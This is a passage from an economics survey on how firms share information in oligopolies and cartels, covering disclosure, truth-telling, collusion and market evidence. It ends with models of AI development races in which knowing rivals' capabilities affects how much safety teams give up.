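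| Firm 1's true cost | Firm 2 expects 0 | Firm 2 expects 3 | Firm 2 expects 4.5 | Firm 2 expects 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 20.25 | 18.06 | 16 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 9 | 7.56 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1 |

Suppose firm 1 stays silent whatever its cost. Firm 2 then expects the average, 3. If firm 1's cost is 0, it earns 20.25 by staying silent and 25 by proving its cost, so it proves it. Firm 2 then knows that a silent firm 1 has a cost of 3 or 6, and expects 4.5. If firm 1's cost is 3, it now earns 7.56 by staying silent and 9 by proving its cost, so it proves it too. Only a cost of 6 gives firm 1 any reason to stay silent, so firm 2 can infer that cost from its silence.

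Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on rivals assuming the worst of a silent firm. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014) studies such beliefs in general and shows that full disclosure also requires rich enough evidence. In the example, firm 1 needs proof that its cost is no higher than it claims, and proof that its cost is no lower would not help.

Firm 1 would have promised disclosure beforehand anyway, because its average profit is 11.67 with disclosure and 10.50 without. But unravelling also happens where firms would have preferred a ban on disclosure. Two price-setters with private costs, for example, do better if both conceal them. But once a price-setter knows that its cost is high, it wants its rival to know too, because the rival will then charge more. The firms with the highest costs disclose first and the rest follow. Quantity-setters with identical products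 and forecasts of common demand would also prefer a ban, but they disclose too, starting with the firms whose forecasts are lowest.

A legal ban on exchange would raise profits in both markets. It would also help the price-setters' customers but harm the quantity-setters' customers.

### When a firm may know nothing

Others can tell that a silent firm is withholding information only if they know it has some. Jansen (2008), in *Information Acquisition and Strategic Disclosure in Oligopoly*, considered firms that may fail to learn about demand even after paying to do so. A firm that does learn about demand can therefore withhold unwelcome figures and appear to have none.

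Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, tested this idea in a laboratory market. Two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. The price is the demand level minus total output, and the demand level is equally likely to be 240 or 300. Firm 1 never learns the level on its own. Firm 2 learns it with probability 0.9 and can prove what it has learned, but cannot prove that it has learned nothing.

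If firm 2 discloses weak demand and conceals strong demand, firm 1 hears nothing in 55 per cent of cases and then puts the chance of strong demand at 91 per cent. It produces 98.2 units, compared with 100 if it were certain of strong demand. Firm 2 therefore earns 10,183 by concealing strong demand and 10,000 by disclosing it. When demand is weak, disclosure cuts firm 1's output from 98.2 to 80 and raises firm 2's profit from 5,028 to 6,400. If firm 1 knew that firm 2 was always informed, it would infer strong demand from silence, and firm 2 would gain nothing by concealing it.

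Price-setters do the opposite. They disclose strong demand and conceal weak demand, because they want their rivals to charge more.

Jansen found that, under either kind of competition, firms may earn more from selective disclosure than from committing to share everything or nothing, if the cost of acquiring information rises slowly enough. *Partial Information Sharing in Cournot Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2004) found that quantity-setting firms prefer selective disclosure to such a commitment when information is cheap to acquire, while an antitrust authority prefers it when information is expensive.

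### What people do in the laboratory

Jansen and Pollak recruited 210 students in Cologne, most with a background in business or economics, and assigned 30 to each of seven versions of the market. The students first played 20 rounds in which both firms knew demand, then 50 in which they might learn it and, if they did, could choose whether to disclose it. As in Cason's experiment, their opponents changed from round to round. The table shows how often informed students disclosed demand in five of the versions.

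| Market | Who could learn demand | Disclosed weak demand | Disclosed strong demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, identical products | One firm | 97.8% | 46.4% |
| Quantities, identical products | Both firms | 85.5% | 56.1% |
| Quantities, γ = 0.5 | One firm | 81.8% | 13.6% |
| Prices, γ = 0.5 | One firm | 38.9% | 94.7% |
| Prices, γ = 0.5 | Both firms | 41.9% | 84.5% |

The theory predicts that quantity-setters will always disclose weak demand and never strong demand, and that price-setters will do the reverse. In every version, the students leaned in the predicted direction but disclosed more than predicted. In a final round, each student had to decide what to disclose in each case before learning demand. Of the 90 who chose quantities in markets where the prediction was to disclose only weak demand, 42 followed it and 39 disclosed everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that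 some people dislike hiding information because it feels like lying.

The students playing the uninformed firm understood that silence suggested strong demand. In the first version, they produced an average of 85.2 units when they knew demand was weak, 108.5 when they knew it was strong, and 105.3 when they heard nothing.

In one version, demand was weak nine times out of ten, and one firm learned it with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.9. Theory predicts that the poorly informed firm will disclose only strong demand. Its rival probably knows demand already but expects this firm to be cautious, so the main effect of disclosing strong demand is that the rival learns this firm will produce a lot. The poorly informed firms instead disclosed weak demand 93.5 per cent of the time and strong demand 36.6 per cent of the time, much like the other firms.

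Ackert, Church and Sankar had found something similar in 2000, in a pen-and-paper experiment where firms set quantities and only one could disclose. According to Jansen and Pollak, the subjects disclosed bad news about an industry-wide cost more often than good news, but did not adjust their disclosure when the news was about their own firm's cost. People seem to understand that a rival learns about the market from their disclosure, but not that the rival learns what they plan to do. The gain from sharing private costs comes entirely from the rival learning the firm's plans, so the experiments support the theory better for common demand than for private costs.

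In a 2015 version of their paper, Jansen and Pollak report that laboratory experiments confirm unravelling when the people receiving the information get enough feedback.

### When nobody can check

All this assumes that a firm can hide a figure but not falsify it. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* (Ziv, 1993) drops that assumption and proves that firms always mislead their rivals if they can. According to *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014), Ziv argued that cost figures come from internal accounts that no outsider audits, and that a contract punishing false reports might itself break antitrust law. Whether outsiders can check a report also matters for AI labs' capability evaluations.

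In the three-cost example, firm 1 earns most when firm 2 believes firm 1's cost is 0, whatever the true cost. If its cost were 6, convincing firm 2 that it is 0 would quadruple firm 1's profit, from 1 to 4. Firm 1 therefore always claims a cost of 0, firm 2 ignores the claim, and both act as if firm 1 had said nothing.

When demand is common to all firms, those that set quantities want their rivals to think it is weak. In the two-firm market with identical products, signals of weight 1/2 and average demand of 10, firm 1's profit rises by about 0.37 if it understates its signal by 1 and firm 2 believes it, because firm 2 then produces 0.11 less. Honest pooling, by comparison, lowers each firm's profit by only 0.006. Firms that set prices have the opposite temptation, to exaggerate demand and their own costs.

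Ziv's remedy is to attach a payment to each claim, high enough that only a firm telling the truth would make it. The firm might waste the money publicly, for example on advertising that has no other effect. In the three-cost example, claiming a cost of 6 can be free. A firm with a cost of 6 would gain 1.25 by claiming 3, so the payment for claiming 3 must be 1.25. A firm with a cost of 3 would gain a further 3.25 by claiming 0, so the payment for claiming 0 must be 4.50. A firm with a cost of 0 still pays the 4.50, because it would keep only 19 by claiming 3, against 20.50 by telling the truth.

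These fees average 1.92, but honest disclosure raises firm 1's average profit by only 1.17, so the firm would rather not take part. Ziv found that the fee can be larger or smaller than the gain. He also suggested that rivals pay the fees to each other, which would keep the money in the industry and make honest disclosure much cheaper.

Stadler (2012), in *Simultaneous Signaling in Markets with Private Demand Information*, worked out when firms gain from burning money if each has private information about its own demand. These firms exaggerate their demand whether they set quantities or prices. For two cafés with γ = 0.5 whose demand follows an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones) with mean and variance 1, each gains 0.0392 from honest sharing, and the fee averages 0.0333. In Stadler's family of distributions, the fee always exceeds the gain for price-setters with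 substitute products if the standard deviation of demand is less than about 70 per cent of its mean. Few established businesses face more uncertainty than that.

Goltsman and Pavlov proved that announcements nobody can check convey nothing, however many rounds the firms talk for, if every firm always produces, costs are independent and demand is linear in the rival's output. But they also found that a trusted third party can sometimes get the same firms to report truthfully, without any fee, by controlling what each one learns.

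In their numerical example, the price is 3 minus total output, and neither firm can make more than 0.8 units. A firm's unit cost is 0 with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise. If the firms announce their costs to each other, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.0302 if it tells the truth and 0.0485 if it claims a low cost, so it lies. Suppose instead that they report privately to a third party, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies still leads its rival to produce less, but it no longer finds out what the rival will do. Its expected profit from lying falls to 0.0289, less than the 0.0302 it still expects from telling the truth. A low-cost firm produces 0.8 whatever it hears, so it loses nothing by being honest.

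The margin is small, and the scheme fails in this example if the probability of a low cost is below about 0.75. Many trade associations publish only industry totals, and Goltsman and Pavlov argue that withholding the individual figures can make members report more honestly. They conclude that competing firms may have a legitimate reason to exchange data that nobody can verify.

### Misleading by what firms do

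Firms that publish only accurate figures can still mislead their rivals by changing the behavior that the figures record. Spector (2021), in *Market share transparency, signaling and welfare*, models firms with private costs that compete twice and see each other's market shares in between. Without these data, a firm could not infer its rival's output from the price, because demand is too erratic.

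Suppose the products are identical, demand exceeds the average unit cost by 10, and each firm's cost is 1 above or 1 below that average with equal probability. With market-share data, a low-cost firm has to produce enough in the first period that a high-cost firm would not want to imitate it. Its output rises from 3.83 to 4.15, and a high-cost firm's falls from 2.83 to 2.77.

| Effect of market-share data | First period | Second period |
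| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer surplus | +1.92 | −0.14 |
| Profits of both firms together | −0.96 | +0.61 |
| Total surplus | +0.95 | +0.47 |

In the second period, each firm knows the other's cost, so the effects are those of ordinary cost sharing. In the first period, buyers gain much more from the extra output. The firms lose overall, although they would have gained by sharing their costs directly. If the gap between high and low costs is large enough, a high-cost firm would not imitate a low-cost one, so no firm needs to overproduce and only the second-period effects remain.

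Firms that set prices for substitute products want rivals to think their costs are high, so they raise their first-period prices. Spector finds that buyers lose in both periods. Total surplus can rise or fall, but it falls if the firms' possible costs are very close together.

Exchanging the cost figures themselves can have the opposite effect. In the model of Jeitschko and colleagues, firms set prices that their rivals can see, and each charges too much in the first period in a futile attempt to seem high-cost. If a trade association will collect and circulate the firms' cost estimates after they set their first prices, they no longer have a reason to do this. First-period prices fall, and the firms' profits rise only if costs are very uncertain.

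Jin (1994) studied sales reports by firms with private information about demand. A two-firm example shows why these reports affect welfare in the opposite direction from shared forecasts. Two firms that set quantities, with identical products, signals of weight 1/2 and average demand of 10, compete twice under the same demand. Between the two periods, each truthfully reports its sales, and the price is again too erratic to reveal anything. A firm that sells less seems to expect low demand, which leads its rival to produce less in the second period. Each firm therefore cuts its average first-period output from 3.33 to 2.52.

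Neither firm is misled, because each allows for the other's restraint. But total output falls to 5.03, close to the 5 a monopolist would produce. Consumer surplus drops by more than 9 in the first period, and the better information in the second period restores only about 0.03. Pooling forecasts would have helped buyers, but reporting sales leaves them paying close to the monopoly price, even without collusion.

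When firms compete on price, sales reports help buyers. Each firm wants its rival to think demand is strong. If the rival sees the firm's sales but not its price, the firm can create that impression by cutting its price and selling more. If the rival sees the price instead, a high price signals strong demand, and both firms charge more.

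## 1994–2022: collusion and the evidence from real exchanges

The firms in the earlier sections compete once, or at most twice. The members of a real trade association face one another every month for years, so a firm can punish a rival later for what the rival does now. That threat can keep prices up without any contract, and it works better when firms can see one another's past prices and sales. This is the main reason competition authorities worry about information exchange.

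### How soon a firm must notice cheating

Suppose two firms sell identical products and each choose how much to produce, with demand always at its average of m = 10. If they compete, each produces 3.33 and earns 11.11 a month. If each produces 2.5, half a monopolist's output, each earns 12.50. But if one firm produces 2.5, the other earns the most by producing 3.75, which brings it 14.06.

Suppose both firms follow a trigger strategy. Each produces 2.5 as long as the other does, and goes back to 3.33 for good once it learns that the other has cheated. A cheater then earns an extra 1.56 a month until its rival notices, and loses 1.39 a month from then on. Let δ be what a dollar earned next month is worth to the firm today. It is less than 1 because firms prefer to have money sooner and because the market may not last. If the rival takes T months to notice, cheating doesn't pay as long as

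δ^T ≥ 1.5625 / (1.5625 + 1.3889) = 0.53

With ten firms the limit rises to 0.75, because each earns only 2.50 a month from colluding and could earn 7.56 by cheating. The next table shows how many months of unnoticed cheating the arrangement can survive.

| Value today of a dollar next month (δ) | Two firms | Ten firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | collusion fails | collusion fails |
| 0.60 | 1 | collusion fails |
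| 0.90 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 28 |

*Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets in which firms can earn collusive profits without communicating, and of others in which they would have to communicate.

Uncertain demand makes cheating harder to notice. When one of the two firms raises its output from 2.5 to 3.75, the price falls from 5 to 3.75. If demand varies as in the earlier examples, weak demand alone lowers the price at least that much in about one month in ten. In a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms that see only the price start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, so wars break out even though nobody has cheated. If a trade association published each firm's sales, its members could tell weak demand from cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, trace the general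 view that such data help cartels to a 1964 article by George Stigler.

### Totals and individual figures

A trade association can also publish only the industry total. If one of ten equal-sized firms sells a tenth more than its agreed share, the total rises by 1 per cent, which ordinary variation in sales could easily hide. The total doesn't show who cheated either, so the other firms can only punish everyone, themselves included.

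When an industry has only two firms, each can work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information Exchange in Cartels*, report that Japan's competition authority refused for this reason to let the only two makers of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, exchange even aggregate data.

In their 1995 report on European industry, Kühn and Vives advised authorities to act against exchanges of individual firms' prices and quantities and to tolerate exchanges of aggregate statistics. The one-period models support this advice, because firms in them rarely need individual figures. When firms have equally precise signals of common demand, the average signal contains everything they can learn from one another. When quantity-setters have private costs and their products are equally close substitutes, a firm's best output depends only on its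 own cost and the total of its rivals' costs. In both cases, publishing the total would change profits and surplus exactly as a full exchange would, but would help a cartel much less in detecting a member that cheats.

### Cartels that prefer secrecy

Oddly, then, some cartels have chosen to share only totals. In the 1990s, eight firms formed a cartel in isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors. At meetings about the Italian market, they passed round a calculator and each entered its own sales, so that they all saw the total but not each other's figures. Makers of copper plumbing tubes at first circulated a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries, but from 1998 a statistical bureau sent them only totals. These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to obey it cannot explain why they shared only totals.

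Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of information on a cartel. Members with more information can detect cheating more easily and set a price that better fits the market. But a member who wants to cheat can also use the information to choose when and where.

The last effect dominates when a cartel divides up the market and each firm stays out of the others' territories. A firm can then tell from its own lost customers that a rival has entered its territory, and it doesn't need figures from other territories to set its own price. Those figures mainly help a firm that wants to break the agreement and sell in another's territory. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under these conditions, the more precisely firms can observe one another, the higher δ has to be for the cartel to hold.

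In one of their examples, each of ten firms can supply its home market at no cost and any other market at a cost of 1 per unit. Sales in each market equal 3 minus the price when demand is weak and 4 minus the price when it is strong. Demand has an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, so a firm charges 1.60 at home after weak demand and 1.90 after strong demand. A rival that doesn't know which price it will face does best to undercut the lower one, and expects to earn 1.14 in that market. If it knows how strong demand was last period, it can undercut the actual price and expects to earn 1.34 on average. In every period, half the markets have strong demand, so the industry total doesn't reveal which ones do. If firms see only that total, they can sustain the cartel when δ is at least 0.79. If they also see one another's prices and sales, δ must be at least 0.81.

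When a firm cannot be sure of noticing a rival's raid on its customers, a cartel does best if its members have a moderate amount of information about one another. Failed raids go unnoticed if firms know nothing about one another, but a raider who knows everything can wait for the best moment.

According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, full transparency is best for a cartel whose members repeatedly compete on quantity, or on price with differentiated products, if demand is linear. The two-firm market meets these conditions, so the usual worry that sharing individual data helps firms collude applies to it.

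The evidence from actual cartels is thin. Of four European cartels that relied heavily on totals, three had divided up the market, compared with ten of 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that differences like this are not statistically significant. They also mention a simpler explanation for sharing totals, that firms may be more willing to hand over their figures if rivals will see only the sum. This is close to Goltsman and Pavlov's argument about honest reporting, though it matters less where the cartel can audit its members.

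*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a ring of firms that took turns winning contracts at auction. When the ring feared that a member might defect, it kept the designated winner's bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose. A defector then had to guess how low to bid and might still lose the auction.

These findings weaken a common defence. According to MIT News, firms under investigation for price-fixing can argue that they shared too little information to be colluding. Clarke's inference that firms that share information must be colluding has many exceptions, as does the idea that firms that don't share it must be competing.

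### Exchanging list prices

Executives of Europe's truck makers met regularly and told one another their gross list prices, which each company's staff later turned into the prices that dealers and buyers paid. Harrington (2022), in *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices*, argued that the law on such exchanges lacked an economic basis. European guidelines object to them because they reduce "strategic uncertainty", but he knew of no theoretical or empirical study showing that less strategic uncertainty raises prices. American courts hold that exchanging prices can sometimes help competition, and he found no economic study supporting that either.

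Harrington, an expert witness for truck buyers suing the manufacturers, proposed his own theory. Each firm first sets a list price. The firms' executives then exchange these prices, and each can still change their own firm's price, but only at some cost, such as having to reconvene a pricing committee or overrule the sales department.

For example, suppose each firm in the two-firm market with γ = 0.5 and m = 10 can charge either the competitive price, 3.33, or the monopoly price, 5. The table gives firm 1's profit.

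| | Firm 2 charges 3.33 | Firm 2 charges 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 charges 3.33 | 14.81 | 18.52 |
| Firm 1 charges 5 | 11.11 | 16.67 |

Without an exchange, each firm does best to charge 3.33 whatever the other does. Now suppose the firms exchange prices and that changing a price afterwards costs 2.50. If both have set 5, a firm would gain only 1.85 by undercutting the other, so it leaves its price alone. If only one has set 5, that firm would gain 3.70 by matching its rival's lower price, so it does. A firm that starts at 3.33 therefore earns 14.81 instead of the 16.67 it would earn if both set 5, so both firms set 5, the monopoly price, without agreeing on it.

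The result holds when changing the price costs between 1.85 and 3.70. If it costs less, the firms undercut each other after the exchange. If it costs more, neither can respond to a low price, so both start low. There is also an equilibrium in which both charge 3.33. Harrington argues that firms would not take the legal risk of an exchange unless they expected the higher prices.

The effect is smaller if firms can choose any price. In the two-firm market, the exchange then raises prices by at most 9 per cent when γ is 0.5 and 58 per cent when γ is 0.9. In Harrington's own linear example, the rise in list prices reaches 90 per cent when products are identical.

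The theory depends on list prices influencing what customers pay. Montero (2026) quotes a member of a sewing thread cartel who testified that only very small clients paid the listed prices, which were "essentially 'fictitious'". The theory also assumes that firms report honestly, which Harrington concedes may require them to meet repeatedly. Harrington discusses a 2019 model by Myatt and Ronayne in which exchanging list prices lowers the average price that customers pay. He answers that firms could achieve the same benefit by publishing their list prices, so the model is no reason to allow private exchanges.

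### What happened in real markets

Average prices can help distinguish the theories, for the same reason that average output can in Kirby's test for collusion. If prices rise and stay up after an exchange begins, the one-period theory probably isn't the explanation. Collusion isn't the only alternative, though, because Jin and Spector showed that firms can also change their average output or price to mislead rivals who will see the figures.

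The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American cane sugar refiners, operated from 1928 to 1936. It collected each firm's production and deliveries and returned only aggregate figures, and the larger firms blocked attempts to exchange sales data. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) found no sign that members misreported, although they sometimes withheld their figures. This is closer to the selective disclosure in Jansen's models than to Ziv's prediction that firms will lie whenever nobody can check. The larger firms also resembled Clarke's better-informed firm in refusing to share, though they may have had other reasons.

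Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, relied on narrative evidence to study the Institute's effect on prices. The Institute raised prices by getting refiners to adopt the same business practices, which made price cuts easier to see. It did not fix prices or output. Members also used its meetings to decide whether someone had cheated and to make sure that others did not mistake an innocent move for cheating. The case supports only part of the collusion theory. Transparency raised prices, but some refiners cheated and the others retaliated only mildly, whereas in a trigger strategy a single breach ends cooperation for good.

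Denmark provides a more direct test. Its producers of ready-mixed concrete gave customers secret discounts, which the competition authority took as a sign of weak competition. In 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, each with only a few producers. Within a year, average prices of those grades had risen by 15 to 20 per cent. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publication had allowed the firms to compete less intensely on price.

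This is the result to expect if producers follow a trigger strategy. A producer can use a secret discount to win a customer from its rival and keep the gain for some time. Once the authority publishes discounts, the rival finds out at the next publication, so T is shorter. The study therefore supports the collusion theory, although a comparison of prices before and after a single change cannot rule out every other cause. It provides little evidence about the one-period theory, since the authority published past prices and not forecasts of demand or cost.

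Chile provides a better comparison group because it introduced its disclosure rule in stages. From 2012 the government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure* (Luco, 2019) compares areas where the rule was already in force with areas where it was not. Disclosure raised stations' margins by 9 per cent on average. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol. Those areas also had higher incomes, so poorer areas bore more of the cost.

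The website helped drivers find cheaper stations and helped stations watch one another, and on average the second effect was stronger. In Luco's model of coordination, the outcome depends on how many consumers are informed and how long rivals take to observe a price cut. The study tests the collusion theory together with the effect on buyers, which the theory usually leaves out. Publishing data is more dangerous when customers have no use for it or don't look at it.

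Information about future costs had the opposite effect on the same industry. A later Chilean policy limited week-to-week changes in wholesale petrol prices. Lemus and Luco (2020), in *Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs*, found that retail margins fell, and fell more in markets with stronger price leadership, which they use as a sign of coordination. They conclude that less uncertainty about future wholesale prices made it harder for stations to coordinate. This study, too, bears on collusion and not on the one-period theory. The policy made costs steadier for everyone without any exchange of information between firms.

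Competition can also soften when a firm loses information. After an antitrust case about petrol retailers was settled, one retailer lost access to detailed and frequent data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that price competition then weakened. They attribute this to commitment, since rivals know that a firm that cannot see their prices cannot react to them.

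The two-firm market with γ = 0.5 and m = 10 gives a simple version. If the firms set prices at the same time, each charges 3.33 and earns 14.81. If firm 1 must set its price first and firm 2 sees that price before choosing its own, firm 1 charges 3.57 and firm 2 charges 3.39. Firm 1 earns 14.88 and firm 2 earns 15.35, so both gain and customers pay more. A settlement that removes one firm from an exchange may therefore leave customers worse off than either a full exchange or none. The study is closer to the opening example, in which one firm sees its rival's output before choosing its own, than to the one-period theory of shared signals or the theory of collusion, neither of which it tests.

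Airlines are the main industry to which researchers have applied the one-period theory itself. In *Exchanges of Cost Information in the Airline Industry*, Armantier and Richard (2003) estimated a model of quantity competition with private costs for American Airlines and United Airlines at Chicago, and used it to predict the effects of the two sharing cost information. The airlines would gain, and passengers would suffer only limited harm. The directions of these effects match the theory's predictions for firms that set quantities and have private costs. But the study doesn't test the theory, because the airlines' reactions to the shared information come from the model.

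### Shared pricing software

Competing firms increasingly use the same outside software to set prices. The software can recommend a price to each firm or only give them information about demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies the effect of the information alone. In its model, firms selling the same product repeatedly compete on price. An intermediary observes demand or cost and decides how much to reveal to make the firms' collusion as profitable as possible.

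An example shows why the intermediary would hold something back. Two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. Total sales are 8 minus the price when demand is weak and 12 minus the price when it is strong, and the two are equally likely. A monopolist that knew demand would charge 4 when it is weak and 6 when it is strong. Colluding firms cannot always do this, because when demand is strong each earns 18 at a price of 6 but could earn almost 36 by charging slightly less. If δ = 0.55, the threat of losing future profits does not deter cheating at that price, so they have to lower it until cheating no longer pays.

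| | Price, weak demand | Price, strong demand | Average profit per firm | Average consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software reveals demand | 4.00 | 2.70 | 10.29 | 25.6 |
| Software reveals nothing | 5.00 | 5.00 | 12.50 | 14.5 |

If the software reveals nothing, the firms never know when cheating would pay most, and they can sustain a steady price of 5, which is more than a monopolist would charge when demand is weak. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that colluding firms do best when the software reveals demand below some level and hides how strong it is above that level. This policy also produces rigid prices and, in some conditions, prices above the monopoly level. They also find that more accurate software lowers consumer surplus whenever better information would lower it under a monopoly.

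The software in this model never recommends a price, so banning only price recommendations would not prevent the outcome. But the outcome requires firms that are already willing to punish a rival for undercutting them, and the model doesn't show that any software now in use works this way.

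## From 2013: AI race models and information about rivals' capabilities

In the models discussed so far, a firm that does slightly worse than its rival loses some sales and keeps the rest. AI developers may instead be in a race where most of the reward goes to whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system, and where hurrying makes that system more dangerous. Since 2013, researchers have developed a second body of theory about such races, including how the risk of disaster changes when rivals learn how capable the others are.

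### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that several later authors have extended. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

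A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the teams. At η = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ = 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any rival that takes all of them. If μ = 4, the average capability gap between two teams is 1.33, which is more than a team loses by being completely safe.

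### Two teams, three states of knowledge

Suppose neither team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount t, its chance of winning rises by t/μ, and winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth sη. But the team would have won anyway half the time, and then its AI is less likely to work, which costs t/2. The gain and the cost balance at

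s = μ/(2η)

or at 1 if this is larger.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. A capable team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster and takes more precautions. In equilibrium

s = x/(1 + η)

again with a maximum of 1.

If both capabilities are public, the gap between them, Δ, decides everything. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must choose a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The leader can therefore set

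s = Δ/η

without tempting the laggard to overtake. The next table shows the winner's safety level for four pairs of teams when μ = 2 and η = 1.

| Capabilities | Each knows its own | Both public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the safety level would be 1 in all four rows. When capabilities are public, teams compete cautiously if their capabilities are far apart and recklessly if they are close. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk of disaster is as follows.

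| μ | η | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to compensate by cutting corners. Public information becomes relatively worse as μ grows. At μ = 4 and η = 1, when teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks if its capability is below 2. This requires both teams to be below 2, which happens 25 per cent of the time. When teams know both capabilities, they take risks if the gap is below 1, which happens 44 per cent of the time.

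The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* says that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other. The fourth row is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that public information can be safer than private information when μ and η are both low. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level at a given gap if capabilities are public, but raises it by only a third if they are private. A team that partly values its rival's success may leave the race to that rival if it knows it is behind, but it can't tell this from its own capability alone.

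The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With μ = 2 and η = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, from 33 to 67 per cent when each knows only its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when all capabilities are known.

In the oligopoly models, firms and buyers often disagreed about whether firms should share information. In the AI race model, the teams prefer the same information regime as the public, provided they decide before they learn their capabilities. Each team's average payoff is the probability that the AI works multiplied by 1 − η/2, so the regime with the lowest risk is also best for the teams.

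### When luck decides part of the race

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but let luck play a part. They had two states in mind, racing for a dangerous military technology. A state that leads by an amount L wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−ML))

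where M is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 60 per cent of the time if M = 4 and 73 per cent if M = 10. As M grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches certainty and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

If both capabilities are public and equal, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(Mη), capped at 1. The next table gives the probability that the technology works when both capabilities are public and η = 1.

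| Decisiveness | Equal capabilities | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M = 4 | 50% | 61% | 85% |
| M = 10 | 20% | 42% | 82% |
| No luck at all | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Public information is dangerous because it shows states when a race is close, and close races are much less dangerous when a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public capabilities are riskier than private ones only if M is above 6. Below that, publishing capabilities reduces the risk. They prove that the risk is never higher when neither state knows either's capability than when each knows only its own, and that greater decisiveness never reduces the risk in either case.

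The advantage of secrecy in their example is not large everywhere above 6, though. At the same μ and η, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues also print a condition for public information to be riskier in a race without luck, but it doesn't match those formulas. For μ of at least 1 + η, the formulas give

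μ > [(1 + η)² + η²] / (3η)

whereas the printed condition has (1 + η)³. At η = 0.5, the switch comes at μ = 1.67, not 2.42.

The results so far assume that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser also tests its technology, each state's precautions protect both, so each has less reason to take them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's choices count, the greater the risk. When nobody knows any capability and η = 1, each state takes half the precautions if the winner's and loser's choices count equally that it would take if only the winner's counted.

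Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race and sped it up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases show how the theory might apply, but the researchers chose them to fit it, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

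### Watching what rivals do

The teams in these models choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. When firms compete over time, what each can observe about its rival also determines whether they can hold back together, as it does in a cartel.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. The firms can keep pace with the threshold or race, and each can punish a rival for racing by racing too.

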